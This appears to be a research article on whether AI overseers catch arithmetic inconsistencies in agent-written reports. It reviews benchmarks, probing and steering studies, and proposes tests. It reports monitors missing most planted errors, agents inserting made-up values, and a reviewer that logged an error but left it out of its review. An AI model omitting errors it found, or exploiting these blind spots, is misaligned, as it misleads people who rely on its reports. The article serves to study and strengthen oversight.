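# Can AI Overseers Catch Arithmetic Inconsistencies That Fit a Plausible Story?

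## Reports, overseers and three kinds of contradiction

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task of many steps, such as searching records, writing and running code, and putting the result into a document. Agents now write financial summaries, research papers and due-diligence reports (reviews of a company's contracts and accounts that a buyer orders before a purchase), and people act on the figures. One error that is hard to spot is a total that differs from the sum of its parts when the surrounding text makes it plausible. Each figure is believable, but they cannot all be true. Other AI models often check these documents, but a model that reads prose well may not catch this kind of error.

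### Why AI models check AI reports

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people who rely on an agent's report often don't see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it, even though they use its numbers to decide whether to fund a project or adopt a method. The researchers studied a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems and wrote up the results. An overseer is any model, program or person that checks an AI agent's work. In this benchmark, the overseer was a language model, which audited all 135 papers for integrity and passed 21. A second AI judge, using a different vendor's model, regraded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the first had.

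People cannot do all this checking themselves. Public companies already file more statements than human reviewers can fully inspect, according to *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026). Agents add to the load. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they may work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too long, too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of limited human oversight during training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outdo people at most of the skills a task requires. One common approach is to break a task that people cannot judge into smaller ones that they can, then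 combine the verdicts on the pieces into a verdict on the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this approach and says it is unclear whether such schemes work for open-ended research. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a scheme in production.

Checking the figures in a report is much easier. If the report lists every part of a total, anyone can confirm in seconds whether the total equals their sum. An AI overseer that fails at this would probably be unreliable on questions without such a clear, checkable answer.

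### Three kinds of contradiction

Research on contradiction in text is older than language models. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) proposed that two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". They chose this over the strict logical definition, that no possible world makes both sentences true, because it is closer to what human readers consider a contradiction. The sentences must also be about the same thing, so a sentence about a moon of Pluto that is 25 miles across does not contradict one about Titan, a much larger moon.

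Three kinds of contradiction matter within a report. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted all three, among other errors, in a collection of mostly Chinese financial documents. The examples below come from that paper.

A *narrative conflict* is a pair of statements about events, causes or properties that contradict each other in a way a reader can see without calculating anything. In one example, a single sentence in a notice describes a project as not eligible for bidding and as open for public bidding.

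A *numeric mismatch* gives the same quantity two different values in different places, such as a tax rate of 6% on one page and 8% on another. De Marneffe and her co-authors class this type as easy to detect, because software can often find it without understanding the whole sentence. It made up 29% of the 131 contradictory pairs that they collected from news stories, Wikipedia and similar sources. Researchers still often test for it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), agents write due-diligence reports from folders of documents in which the experimenters have changed a recurring value in some places but not others. The experimenters planted 73 of these mismatches across 11 tasks.

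An *arithmetic inconsistency* is a set of figures that look acceptable individually but break a relation that must hold among them, such as a sum. One document in the collection by He and colleagues lists annual demand for artificial hip joints as 285,995 units and divides it by material into 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. Those three add up to only 276,609, because the last should have been 10,428, but a reader going down the list has no particular reason to question 1,042. The 2008 typology has no category for this, since its numeric type covers two numbers given for the same thing, and here each number is given once.

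The difference between the second kind and the third can be small. The text of another of their documents states that national railway passenger volume grew by 10.9% in 2024. A table further down gives the growth as 5.7%, with volumes of 4.085 billion for 2024 and 3.865 billion for 2023. A careful reader can find this numeric mismatch by comparing the two percentages. If the 5.7% were deleted from the table, the same false claim would become an arithmetic inconsistency. The volumes would still contradict it, but the reader would have to divide one by the other to find out.

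### A sales report with a wrong total

A small invented report shows how such an error goes undetected. A company sells one product in three regions and has no other revenue. Its agent writes a yearly summary, version A, with these figures.

| Item | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, North (thousand dollars) | | 412 |
| Sales, South (thousand dollars) | | 287 |
| Sales, West (thousand dollars) | | 198 |
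| Total revenue, as stated (thousand dollars) | 900 | 987 |
| Units sold | 30,000 | 29,900 |

The text says that revenue grew almost 10% and that list prices did not change.

The three regions add up to 897. The stated total of 987 has two digits the wrong way round, and the slip reverses the message of the report:

- from the stated total, 987 / 900 − 1 = 9.7% growth;
- from the parts, 897 / 900 − 1 = a fall of 0.3%.

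Each sentence here is plausible on its own, including those that give sales of 412 in the North and a total of 987. An overseer that checks the growth claim will even find that "almost 10%" agrees with the two totals. A different calculation exposes the error, but its result, 897, appears nowhere in the document. The overseer therefore has to work out one of the two conflicting figures itself, whereas in a narrative conflict or a numeric mismatch the document states both conflicting claims.

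An auditor could find the error by adding up the column (footing), by comparing the 9.7% growth with the slightly lower unit count and unchanged list prices (a ratio test), or by tracing the 987 back to its source record.

Real agents are prone to this mixture of good prose and bad figures. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on realistic financial tasks, two agents did well at extracting information from documents and writing coherent rationales, but badly at the spreadsheets. Both often typed in fixed values where a formula belonged, and a total entered that way doesn't update when someone corrects one of its parts. Some outputs also contained made-up values that were hard to find among the valid results without detailed inspection.

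Still, arithmetic seems to account for few errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 190 wrong answers from financial agents by cause. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only 2 to errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. In one case, an agent read the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

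The count is a less reliable guide to reports like version A because a single call to a language model assigned the labels and no person validated them. The labels also record only the earliest cause of each wrong answer, so a figure that an agent copied wrongly would count as a source error even if it also meant that a sum no longer added up. The number of wrong answers that an addition would have exposed could therefore be well above 2, though it is probably far below 190.

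### Recall and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how good a checker is, and either one alone can mislead. *Recall* is the share of errors that the checker flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of correct reports that it flags.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports contain one error each, and a checker has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 bad reports and 95 of the 950 good ones. Fewer than a third of its 135 alarms are real, so the people who follow them up will soon check less carefully. If errors are rarer, an even smaller share of the alarms will be real.

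Published results often report either detections or false positives, but not both. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best system may be good at telling errors from correct text, or it may flag nearly everything.

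The second possibility is plausible. In the full set of financial statements that Panda generated, 97.8% contain a planted error, so a program that always answers "error" would be right 97.8% of the time but useless. Some models came close to doing this. On a smaller set with 43 clean statements, and with a prompt that listed the relations to check, nine of fourteen model runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements, while one run flagged none.

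In the documents that He and colleagues assembled, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that require reasoning across a document, and 28% of its flags were right. Two second-year finance students, working on a sample of 100 documents, found 44% of these errors, and 85% of their flags were right. A flag counted as right only if it also named the type of error, so some of the flags counted as wrong pointed at real problems.

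Recall also differed by kind of contradiction. GPT-4o found 68% of the conflicting statements, 60% of the numerical inconsistencies and 22% of the calculation errors. Those tests date from May 2025 and the model is several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. Their order is more interesting, since one would expect it if reading for conflicts and calculating were different skills.

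### Knowing how to add, and adding

Lack of mathematical ability is no longer a good explanation for a missed sum. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Version A therefore tests whether an overseer adds 412, 287 and 198 at all, and whether it interprets the total of 897 correctly.

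Williams allows that this kind of skill may not carry far beyond mathematics and coding, and there is some evidence that it does not carry over to reviewing by itself. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents reviewed a scientific manuscript whose data were crudely fabricated, with every result ending in the same decimal digits. Noticing this takes no calculation, and their instructions were to give a low score for any serious issue. Nearly all of them missed the pattern and wrote about smaller flaws. Only Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, caught it. A single task can't show how often agents miss such problems, but weak arithmetic evidently doesn't explain these failures.

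An overseer can also find an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that keeps a log while it investigates a paper. On 115 papers with one planted error each, the system mentioned the error in its review 27% of the time, more than the systems it was compared with, some of which ran on far larger models. Most of the failures involved overlooked numerical inconsistencies or mistakes about the direction of causation. In others, the system recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. An overseer of version A that calculates 897, notes the gap of 90 and then approves the report has failed in the same way.

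## Are noticing story conflicts and noticing number conflicts separate abilities?

In the financial documents that He and colleagues assembled, GPT-4o found 68% of the conflicting statements and only 22% of the calculation errors. It is tempting to infer that models have one ability for stories and another for numbers. But a student who gets 68% on the short questions of an exam and 22% on the long ones doesn't need two abilities to explain the marks. The full argument for separate abilities has four premises:

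1. A given model finds some types of conflict more often than others.
2. The best model changes with the type. If model X finds more story conflicts and model Y more number conflicts, a single scale from weak to strong can't explain both results.
3. The gap survives when the conflicts are equally hard in other respects: documents of the same length, conflicting passages the same distance apart, and the same number of reasoning steps.
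4. Some intervention, such as a new prompt or a change inside the model, improves one kind of detection and leaves the other where it was.

Detection rates clearly differ by type of conflict. The best model sometimes differs too, though the clearest example involves no numbers. These differences don't establish that the abilities are separate, because the experiments that come closest to matching the conflicts, or to changing one ability without the other, don't include sums.

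### Detection rates by type

An older test seems to contradict the financial result. *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) presented ContraDoc, a dataset of 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. The documents came from news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages. To create the contradictions, GPT-4 wrote statements that conflicted with something in the text, and software inserted one into each document, either next to the original statement or in its place. Human annotators checked the results and labelled each contradiction with one or more of eight types.

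For the comparison by type, the model was told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to show it. The table gives the share of documents for which those five included the planted sentence. Five sentences picked at random would include it 16% of the time.

| Type of contradiction | Documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 65 | 58.5% | 87.7% |
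| Negation | 87 | 56.3% | 85.1% |
| Content (a changed attribute of a person or event) | 288 | 43.4% | 74.7% |
| Relation between people or things | 25 | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Factual (needs outside knowledge) | 54 | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| Perspective or opinion | 101 | 25.7% | 61.4% |
| Causal | 36 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Emotion or mood | 86 | 29.1% | 50.0% |

Both models did best on "numeric" contradictions, but in ContraDoc these involve no real calculation. They are mismatched numbers and numbers outside a stated range. In ContraDoc's example, a text says all kidney donors were aged 20 to 45 and then mentions a 70-year-old donor.

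So "number conflicts" is too coarse a category. Results on the financial documents also suggest this, since GPT-4o did nearly as well there on numerical inconsistencies as on conflicting statements, but far worse on calculation errors. If there is a divide, it seems to be between conflicts that a reader can see and conflicts that a reader has to compute, and it may have little to do with whether they involve words or digits.

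Genre may also explain part of the spread in ContraDoc. About 40% of the stories contain a contradiction of emotion or mood, compared with 5.3% of the Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4 did much better on Wikipedia (82.0%) than on stories (62.4%), perhaps because stories are harder. Surprisingly, GPT-4 found 89.0% of the contradictions whose two halves were more than four sentences apart, but only 50.7% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues suggest that near and far contradictions differ in their mix of types. If so, differences between types may partly reflect distance.

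In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how completely GPT-4o and LLaMA3.2-90B list the conflicting sentences in ContraDoc and in a new version with two planted sentences per document. Their method deletes the sentences the model has flagged and prompts it again with the shortened document until it reports nothing more. A final call then filters the list. This beat the other prompting methods they tried, so an overseer that stops at its first finding probably misses others. Their main comparisons pool the eight types of conflict, so they don't update the 2023 table.

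People also find some kinds of error more easily than others. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested a checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini and two professional web novelists on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found between 57% and 63% of the errors in four of the five categories and 35% in the fifth, narrative style. The novelists found, on average, 24.2% of the characterization errors but only 6.8% of the errors of factual detail, a category that mixes wrong quantities with changed names and appearances.

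The checker ran a separate prompt for each category, with a list of what to look for, whereas the novelists studied the categories beforehand and then read each story for everything at once. Detection rates for each category therefore depend partly on what a checker is looking for, and a low rate for sums might just mean that nobody was asked to check them.

### Planted errors in conference papers

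Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted story conflicts and number conflicts in the same set of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Two models that accept text and images, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. The submission deadline fell after both models' training cutoffs, so neither could have memorized them.

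Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts by replacing short pieces of text. The evidence against each altered statement stayed in the manuscript, so that a careful reviewer could find it. The errors came in eight subtypes, including:

- changed numbers, such as an abstract that claims a 2.5× speed-up where the results give 2.25×;
- invalid statistics, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, when the usual threshold is 0.05;
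- reversed statements, such as a claim to train and test on the same data where the set-up section describes separate data;
- reversed trends, such as accuracy that "degrades with depth" when the tables show it improving;
- descriptions of figures that contradict the figures.

Each model reviewed every manuscript three times under each condition. The conditions varied whether the model received the figures and whether the manuscript listed authors from prestigious institutions, authors from obscure ones or no authors. For the manuscripts with errors, Alharbi also compared a natural request for a review with one that added an instruction to verify. This produced 9,900 reviews. Pixtral-Large judged whether each review had identified the planted errors, counting an error as found only if the review got both its location and nature right. Alharbi rechecked 63 of these judgments and agreed with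 92.1% of them.

With the natural prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When a one-sentence instruction asked them to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, claims about figures against the images, and references to figures and tables against their content, they still found only 22.2%.

The averages hide large differences. These are the shares found with the natural prompt:

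| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistics | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Changed number | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Reversed trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 145 errors | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The models also distinguished weak papers from strong ones less sharply than human reviewers did. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers a mean score of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' means for every group lay between 7.0 and 8.1. Adding figures led the models to give higher scores and detect fewer errors. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. Author identity had no measurable effect on scores or error detection. When Qwen2.5-VL acted as editor, its decisions matched the conference's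 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

The contrast between 0.01 and 0.36 is the most striking result on whether the two abilities are separate. Qwen2.5-VL almost never noticed a changed number, but it found more than a quarter of the invalid statistics, so it could detect some numerical errors. The two kinds of error also differ in how far apart the conflicting details are. A p-value of 0.08 is in the same sentence as the word "significantly", whereas the true speed-up may be several pages away from the false one. Qwen2.5-VL may therefore have trouble connecting distant passages rather than trouble with numbers.

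Pixtral-Large's scores of 0.36 on numbers and 0 on reversed trends are weak evidence that it is good at numbers and bad at stories. A zero doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding, because items that are slightly too hard and items that are far too hard give the same score. The argument would also require the models' ranking to change between the two tasks, and two models that both score zero on reversed trends can't be ranked on that task.

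The sample is also small. If the 145 errors were spread evenly over the eight subtypes, there would be about 18 reversed trends, and finding none of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 15%. Reviewing the same errors repeatedly doesn't reduce this uncertainty much. And a reversed trend isn't purely a story conflict, because a reader often has to scan a column of figures to see which way they move.

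Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. This could favour it in ways that are hard to estimate, though it didn't know which model had written each review when judging. Both models are also old (Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025), so their rates are weak evidence of what a current overseer would find.

Better models and procedures do much better on a similar task. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) created 1,164 test papers, each with one planted contradiction, from 257 originals. Their system reads a paper in three passes before it writes a review. Running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, counting a contradiction as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. The best existing system found about a quarter as many. Part of this gain came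 from the model, since an older review system improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same version of Claude and changed little else.

### Does the best model change with the type?

Pixtral-Large beat Qwen2.5-VL on invalid statistics and changed numbers, and the two models tied on trends. On those three subtypes, one could call Pixtral-Large simply the better reviewer.

Alharbi's totals leave room for a different answer, though. Let *f* be the share of changed numbers among all the planted errors. In the text-only condition, the errors of other types that each model found, as a share of all 145, come to

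- 0.11 − 0.01*f* for Qwen2.5-VL;
- 0.18 − 0.36*f* for Pixtral-Large.

Qwen2.5-VL is ahead on these other errors if 0.35*f* is greater than 0.07, that is, if changed numbers made up more than a fifth of the total, or 29 errors. Since it was far behind on invalid statistics, it would then have to lead on another type of error, perhaps reversed statements. The argument depends on such a change in ranking. However, if the errors were spread evenly over the subtypes, changed numbers would make up only an eighth of them. In the condition with figures, they would have to make up almost half for Qwen2.5-VL to be ahead. So this is only a possibility, though one worth checking in the data that Alharbi released.

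Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, found that the ranking of five models stayed fairly stable across types of error. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors that undermine a central claim, in 713 versions of recent machine learning papers, and asked the five models to list up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 located 39.1% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 located 35.2%, and the other three located between 19.8% and 23.4%.

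This is evidence against separate abilities only if the error types include things like wrong sums, and they probably include few. The prompt asked for conceptual flaws and ruled out superficial mistakes. The researchers then discarded any error that was found or judged too easy by the model that had planted it. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived these filters, and a last step then removed papers whose files wouldn't compile. A total that doesn't match the sum of its parts seems unlikely to survive. Xi and colleagues also cite Son and colleagues (2025), who collected 91 errors that people had annotated in 83 real papers. Real errors avoid the oddities of planted ones, but 91 is a small number to divide by type and then by model.

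In *FLAWS*, the ranking of two models depended on how many flagged passages counted. Grok 4 beat DeepSeek Reasoner by 8.8% to 5.9% when only the top passage counted, but DeepSeek Reasoner won by 35.2% to 23.4% when up to ten counted. DeepSeek Reasoner typically listed nine passages, while Grok 4 listed four or five. Two models can therefore swap places because one flags more, even if neither understands more than the other. Similarly, a model that flags numbers more readily than statements would seem especially good at noticing number conflicts unless the experiment also measured its false positives by type.

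The clearest change of ranking comes from a study without a numeric category. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of evidence that conflict with each other. In three of their six categories there is a correct answer to find:

- misinformation, where plausible false evidence competes with true evidence;
- temporal conflicts, where claims were true at different times;
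- inferential conflicts, where the disagreement lies in the premises or the reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B on temporal conflicts (65.7% vs. 49.7%) and inferential conflicts (42.4% vs. 38.4%), but lower on misinformation (38.6% vs. 46.0%).

These scores measure whether a model picks the right answer, so they can miss cases where a model notices a conflict but trusts the wrong source. Even so, the result is a problem for the view that there are exactly two abilities. If a change in ranking is enough to separate stories from numbers, it also splits stories into at least two abilities, and probably more if enough categories are tested.

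### The rival explanation: sums take more steps

Perhaps there is only one ability, and arithmetic conflicts need more of it. This explanation is stronger than it may sound.

To find a narrative conflict, a checker has to find two statements and compare them, which makes three steps. To find a wrong total with *n* parts, it has to

- find *n* + 1 figures;
- see that they ought to add up;
- carry out *n* − 1 additions;
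- compare the result with the stated total.

That makes 2*n* + 2 steps. Suppose every step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. If catching a conflicting statement in the financial documents takes three steps, GPT-4o's recall of 68% makes *p* the cube root of 0.68, or about 0.879. Checking a total with five parts takes twelve steps, so the chance of success is 0.879 to the twelfth power, or about 21%, just below GPT-4o's 22% on calculation errors.

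The same account predicts a rate near 68% for numeric mismatches, since they take three steps like a narrative conflict, and the actual rate was 60%. It also fits ContraDoc, where numeric conflicts, which only require comparing numbers, were easier for GPT-4 than causal conflicts, which require some inference. The close match doesn't prove the account, because the steps could be counted differently and five parts is a convenient choice. But a gap between 68% and 22% can be explained without a second ability.

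Errors in sums may also be harder to find for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as their place in the argument. Teo and colleagues had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Every system they tested tended to find fewer errors the further they were from a main claim. A wrong entry in a table is often far from any main claim, although version A's total of 987 is not, since its growth claim depends on that total.

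Another is that planted contradictions in prose can read badly. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 from the same benchmark didn't flow from sentence to sentence. A model may react to an awkward join before it has identified the conflict, and a changed digit doesn't provide that cue.

The number of steps doesn't explain everything. In Yang and colleagues' data, 93.5% of temporal conflicts need at least two inferential steps, but only 25.4% of inferential conflicts do. If only steps mattered, temporal conflicts should be harder, yet GPT-5 got 68.0% of them right and only 43.6% of the inferential ones. The best defence of the rival explanation is that the inferential items contained more evidence, 5.7 pieces on average against 2.3, so a model had more to find and keep track of. Qwen2.5-VL's different rates on invalid statistics and changed numbers are also hard to explain by steps alone,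 since both errors take about three, so the rival explanation would have to attribute that difference to distance.

A fair test would hold these things equal. Version A's wrong total takes eight steps: find four figures, see that they should add up, add twice and compare. A story conflict can take eight as well. Suppose the sales report contained these four statements, scattered over its pages:

- Only the harbour warehouse supplies the West region.
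- The harbour warehouse ships only by rail.
- Its rail line was closed all year.
- Customers in the West received deliveries every month.

A checker has to find all four statements, see that they are related, infer that the warehouse shipped nothing and that the West received nothing, and compare this with the last statement. If overseers found the warehouse conflict much more often than the wrong total, with the same spacing and in reports of the same length, that would be strong evidence against the rival explanation. Finding both equally often would leave little reason to believe in a separate ability for sums.

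Alharbi's experiment and the one by Yang and colleagues, both from late summer 2026, each have half of what such a test needs. Alharbi tested numbers and statements in the same papers, but the changed numbers are mismatches that can be found without adding anything. Yang and colleagues counted the steps but included no numeric conflicts.

A test could also change the story and leave the figures alone. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes a category of this sort in its dataset of 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh, each available as text, synthetic speech and a transcript. Language models rewrote original articles in three ways, two of which contradict or invent facts. The third, "context inconsistency", distorts the meaning or emphasis without an explicit factual error, so it can leave every figure correct.

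The detectors had to classify each item without seeing the original article, and a news story with a shifted emphasis may be internally consistent. Of the five models tested without special training, only one did better than always giving the more common answer, and only on transcripts. Detectors with special training did better, but language models wrote all the altered items in the synthetic data and humans wrote all the originals, so these detectors may have partly learned to recognize a language model's style. Changing the story around fixed figures is a good idea, but to test an overseer, the conflict would have to be within the document.

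### Interventions and internal signals

Alharbi's instruction to verify is the simplest intervention available, and it raised both models' scores. Without figures, Qwen2.5-VL went from 0.11 to 0.22 and Pixtral-Large from 0.18 to 0.25. With figures, they went from 0.06 to 0.16 and from 0.14 to 0.25. But these scores combine all the subtypes, and the instruction covered checks of both numbers and figures in one sentence, so we can't tell from them whether a prompt improves one ability and not the other.

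One test would give the overseer two narrower instructions, one to add up every total and the other to look for statements that contradict each other. If each instruction increased only its own kind of detection, the result would fit either separate abilities or a single ability that the prompt directs, as when a person looking for spelling mistakes misses factual ones. An intervention that mentions neither task would be better evidence of whether the abilities are separate.

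Yang and colleagues noticed that models rely too heavily on whichever piece of evidence comes first. In one category, the first piece accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. To correct this, they recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) for each piece of evidence separately and for all the pieces together. They used the difference between the average of the separate activations and the combined one as a direction, and added a small push in that direction while the model wrote its answer.

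In Llama 3.1 8B, with the push applied at every step of the answer, accuracy rose in all three categories:

- from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts;
- from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation;
- from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts.

This looks like a shared bottleneck, since one correction helped with everything. But in the larger GPT-OSS-20B, a push applied only at the first step raised accuracy on inferential conflicts from 35.7% to 46.8% and lowered it on temporal ones from 63.2% to 59.8%. Both kinds are verbal, so this is another reason to doubt that noticing story conflicts is a single ability. These results don't show how the push would affect a model's recall for wrong totals.

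The same study used probes to look for signs that the models register conflicts before they answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to tell consistent inputs from conflicting ones. For most categories, the probes separated the two well in the middle and late layers. Temporal conflicts became detectable in earlier layers than inferential ones. A single process that needs more layers for harder cases would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of conflict are detected by different mechanisms.

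A model can also register a conflict and fail to report it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The stories in each pair are almost identical, but one contains a sentence that conflicts with something earlier. For example, Mary is a vegetarian and then orders a cheeseburger. Probes on six open models distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy at that sentence, but only 60% to 82% by the end of the story.

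The models' own judgments were worse. When asked to score coherence from 1 to 7, four of the six models rated consistent stories less than one point higher on average than inconsistent ones. The largest difference was 1.66 points, from Llama 3.1 70B. Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem, and it sometimes led a model to object to harmless details. If current overseers behave like this, their missed story conflicts often come from failing to keep or use a signal that was there earlier.

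Among story conflicts, the researchers also found that the probes did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as faded jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentences of both types. A likely reason for the probes' difference is that a model's training data covers formal restaurants, while Mary's diet is described only in the story. A wrong total resembles Mary's case, because general knowledge about companies doesn't reveal that North, South and West had combined sales of $897,000.

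De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected surprise rather than inconsistency. Their models gave the conflicting sentences a lower probability than the same sentences in a consistent story. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues measured a related quantity, entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word as it writes. In two models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with consistency errors than in the text as a whole.

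If overseers notice story conflicts mainly through surprise, that could explain why they would miss wrong sums. "Cheeseburger" is an unlikely word in a story about a vegetarian. But if a model hasn't added up the regions, 987 is as unsurprising as any other three-digit number of about the right size, and the text about growth may even make it more likely. The wrong total would then cause no surprise, so there would be no signal for a probe or prompt to bring out.

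This is speculation, but anyone with an open model could easily test it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to totals of 897 and 987 after the three regional figures of version A. If 897 is much more probable, the model has in effect done the addition, and the problem is getting it to report the discrepancy. If 897 is barely more probable, the model will have to work out the sum explicitly, however good it is at reading.

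## How a plausible explanation protects a wrong figure

An overseer could approve version A for three different reasons:

- *Failure to compare*: it never adds up the regions, so it has no 897 to set against the stated 987.
- *Explaining away*: it calculates 897, sees the gap of 90 and thinks of a reason why both figures might be right.
- *Source preference*: it sees that two sources disagree and sides with the kind it usually trusts, such as the prose.

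All three failures end with a wrong total in an approved report, but they need different remedies. An instruction to add up every column should fix a failure to compare. It would be little help with an overseer that explains differences away, because that overseer has already added up the column.

### A test to tell them apart

Three small changes to version A would separate these failures. The first prints the sum of the regions, 897, next to the table. The second keeps that sum and adds a reason for the growth, such as a new distributor that began ordering in the autumn. The third creates two versions, one with the wrong revenue of 987 in the text and the correct 897 in the table, and one with the two figures swapped. The regions add up to 897 throughout.

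| Change | Failure to compare | Explaining away | Source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the sum, 897 | Most misses disappear | Misses remain | Misses remain |
| Add a reason for the growth | No effect | More misses | No effect |
| Move the wrong value between text and table | No effect | No effect, if the reason stays the same | Right in one version, wrong in the other |

The experimenter has to print the sum in the report before making the other two changes, because a good reason for growth might otherwise stop an overseer from adding the figures at all. The experimenter would also need a correct report with the same sum and story. If the overseer flags the correct report too, printing the sum has only made the overseer more suspicious.

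The overseer's working log would also help. In 1991, Bedard and Biggs asked 21 auditors to think aloud as they worked on a case with a planted error that disturbed several ratios and balances at once. The recordings provide evidence on two steps, seeing the pattern and thinking of a cause for it, and an auditor can fail at either. A language model's log could provide the same kind of evidence, though it may not contain everything the model worked out.

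The evidence on AI overseers is only suggestive so far. Models caught more errors when Alharbi instructed them to verify, as we would expect if they often failed to compare figures, but they still missed most of the errors. *ProReviewer*'s system sometimes recorded an error in its log and then left it out of the review, and a failure to compare figures can't explain that omission.

### Choosing between text and numbers

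In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) isolated models' preference for one source over another. They simulated a risk level that drifts between 0 and 1, and gave models its recent readings, usually sixteen taken a minute apart, along with a short verbal summary of the same period without figures. The models had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5.

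The researchers created a conflict by keeping the readings and writing the summary from a second simulated series that led to the opposite answer. Exactly one source was right, sometimes the text and sometimes the numbers. They tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 such items per setting.

All seven models were very accurate when they saw only the correct source. With both sources in the prompt, they showed different leanings:

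- The four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers. When the text was right, the larger ones fell below 50% accuracy in several conditions.
- Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B leaned towards the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers.
- Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced.

Order mattered for nearly all of them. The source that came later in the prompt usually had more influence, and text gained more from the later position than numbers did.

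Both sources covered the same period and nothing in the prompt indicated which was right, so no reader could average much more than 50% across the two cases. The low scores therefore aren't evidence of bad reasoning. The sensible response would have been to point out the conflict, but the models had to answer A or B, and the researchers read the choice from the probabilities of the two letters. The experiment measures which source a model relies on when it has to pick one, not how often it notices a conflict or whether it would report one if it could. The models are also far smaller than the ones people would now use as overseers.

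Three other settings did contain a clue. When the sources had timestamps and covered different periods, the models mostly followed the more recent one, which was always right. They used signs of unreliability less, such as a series with half its readings missing or a note that the summary drew on corrupted data. If larger models behave similarly, marking a figure as provisional may do little to stop an overseer from relying on it.

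The models did worst when the second source was a forecast. The prompt described an external tool that had analysed the same observations and predicted a value, which was always on the wrong side of 0.5. The Qwen3 models and Gemma often scored close to zero when the observations came before the forecast. The forecast misled Llama and Mistral much less.

The forecast is probably the closest thing in this experiment to version A's total, since both are single numbers that someone else derived from data and both appear alongside that data. An overseer that trusts a finished result over its inputs would accept 987 even when it could see 412, 287 and 198. The analogy is imperfect because a total must equal the sum of its parts, while a forecast can reasonably differ from past readings.

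### Fraud in figures that add up

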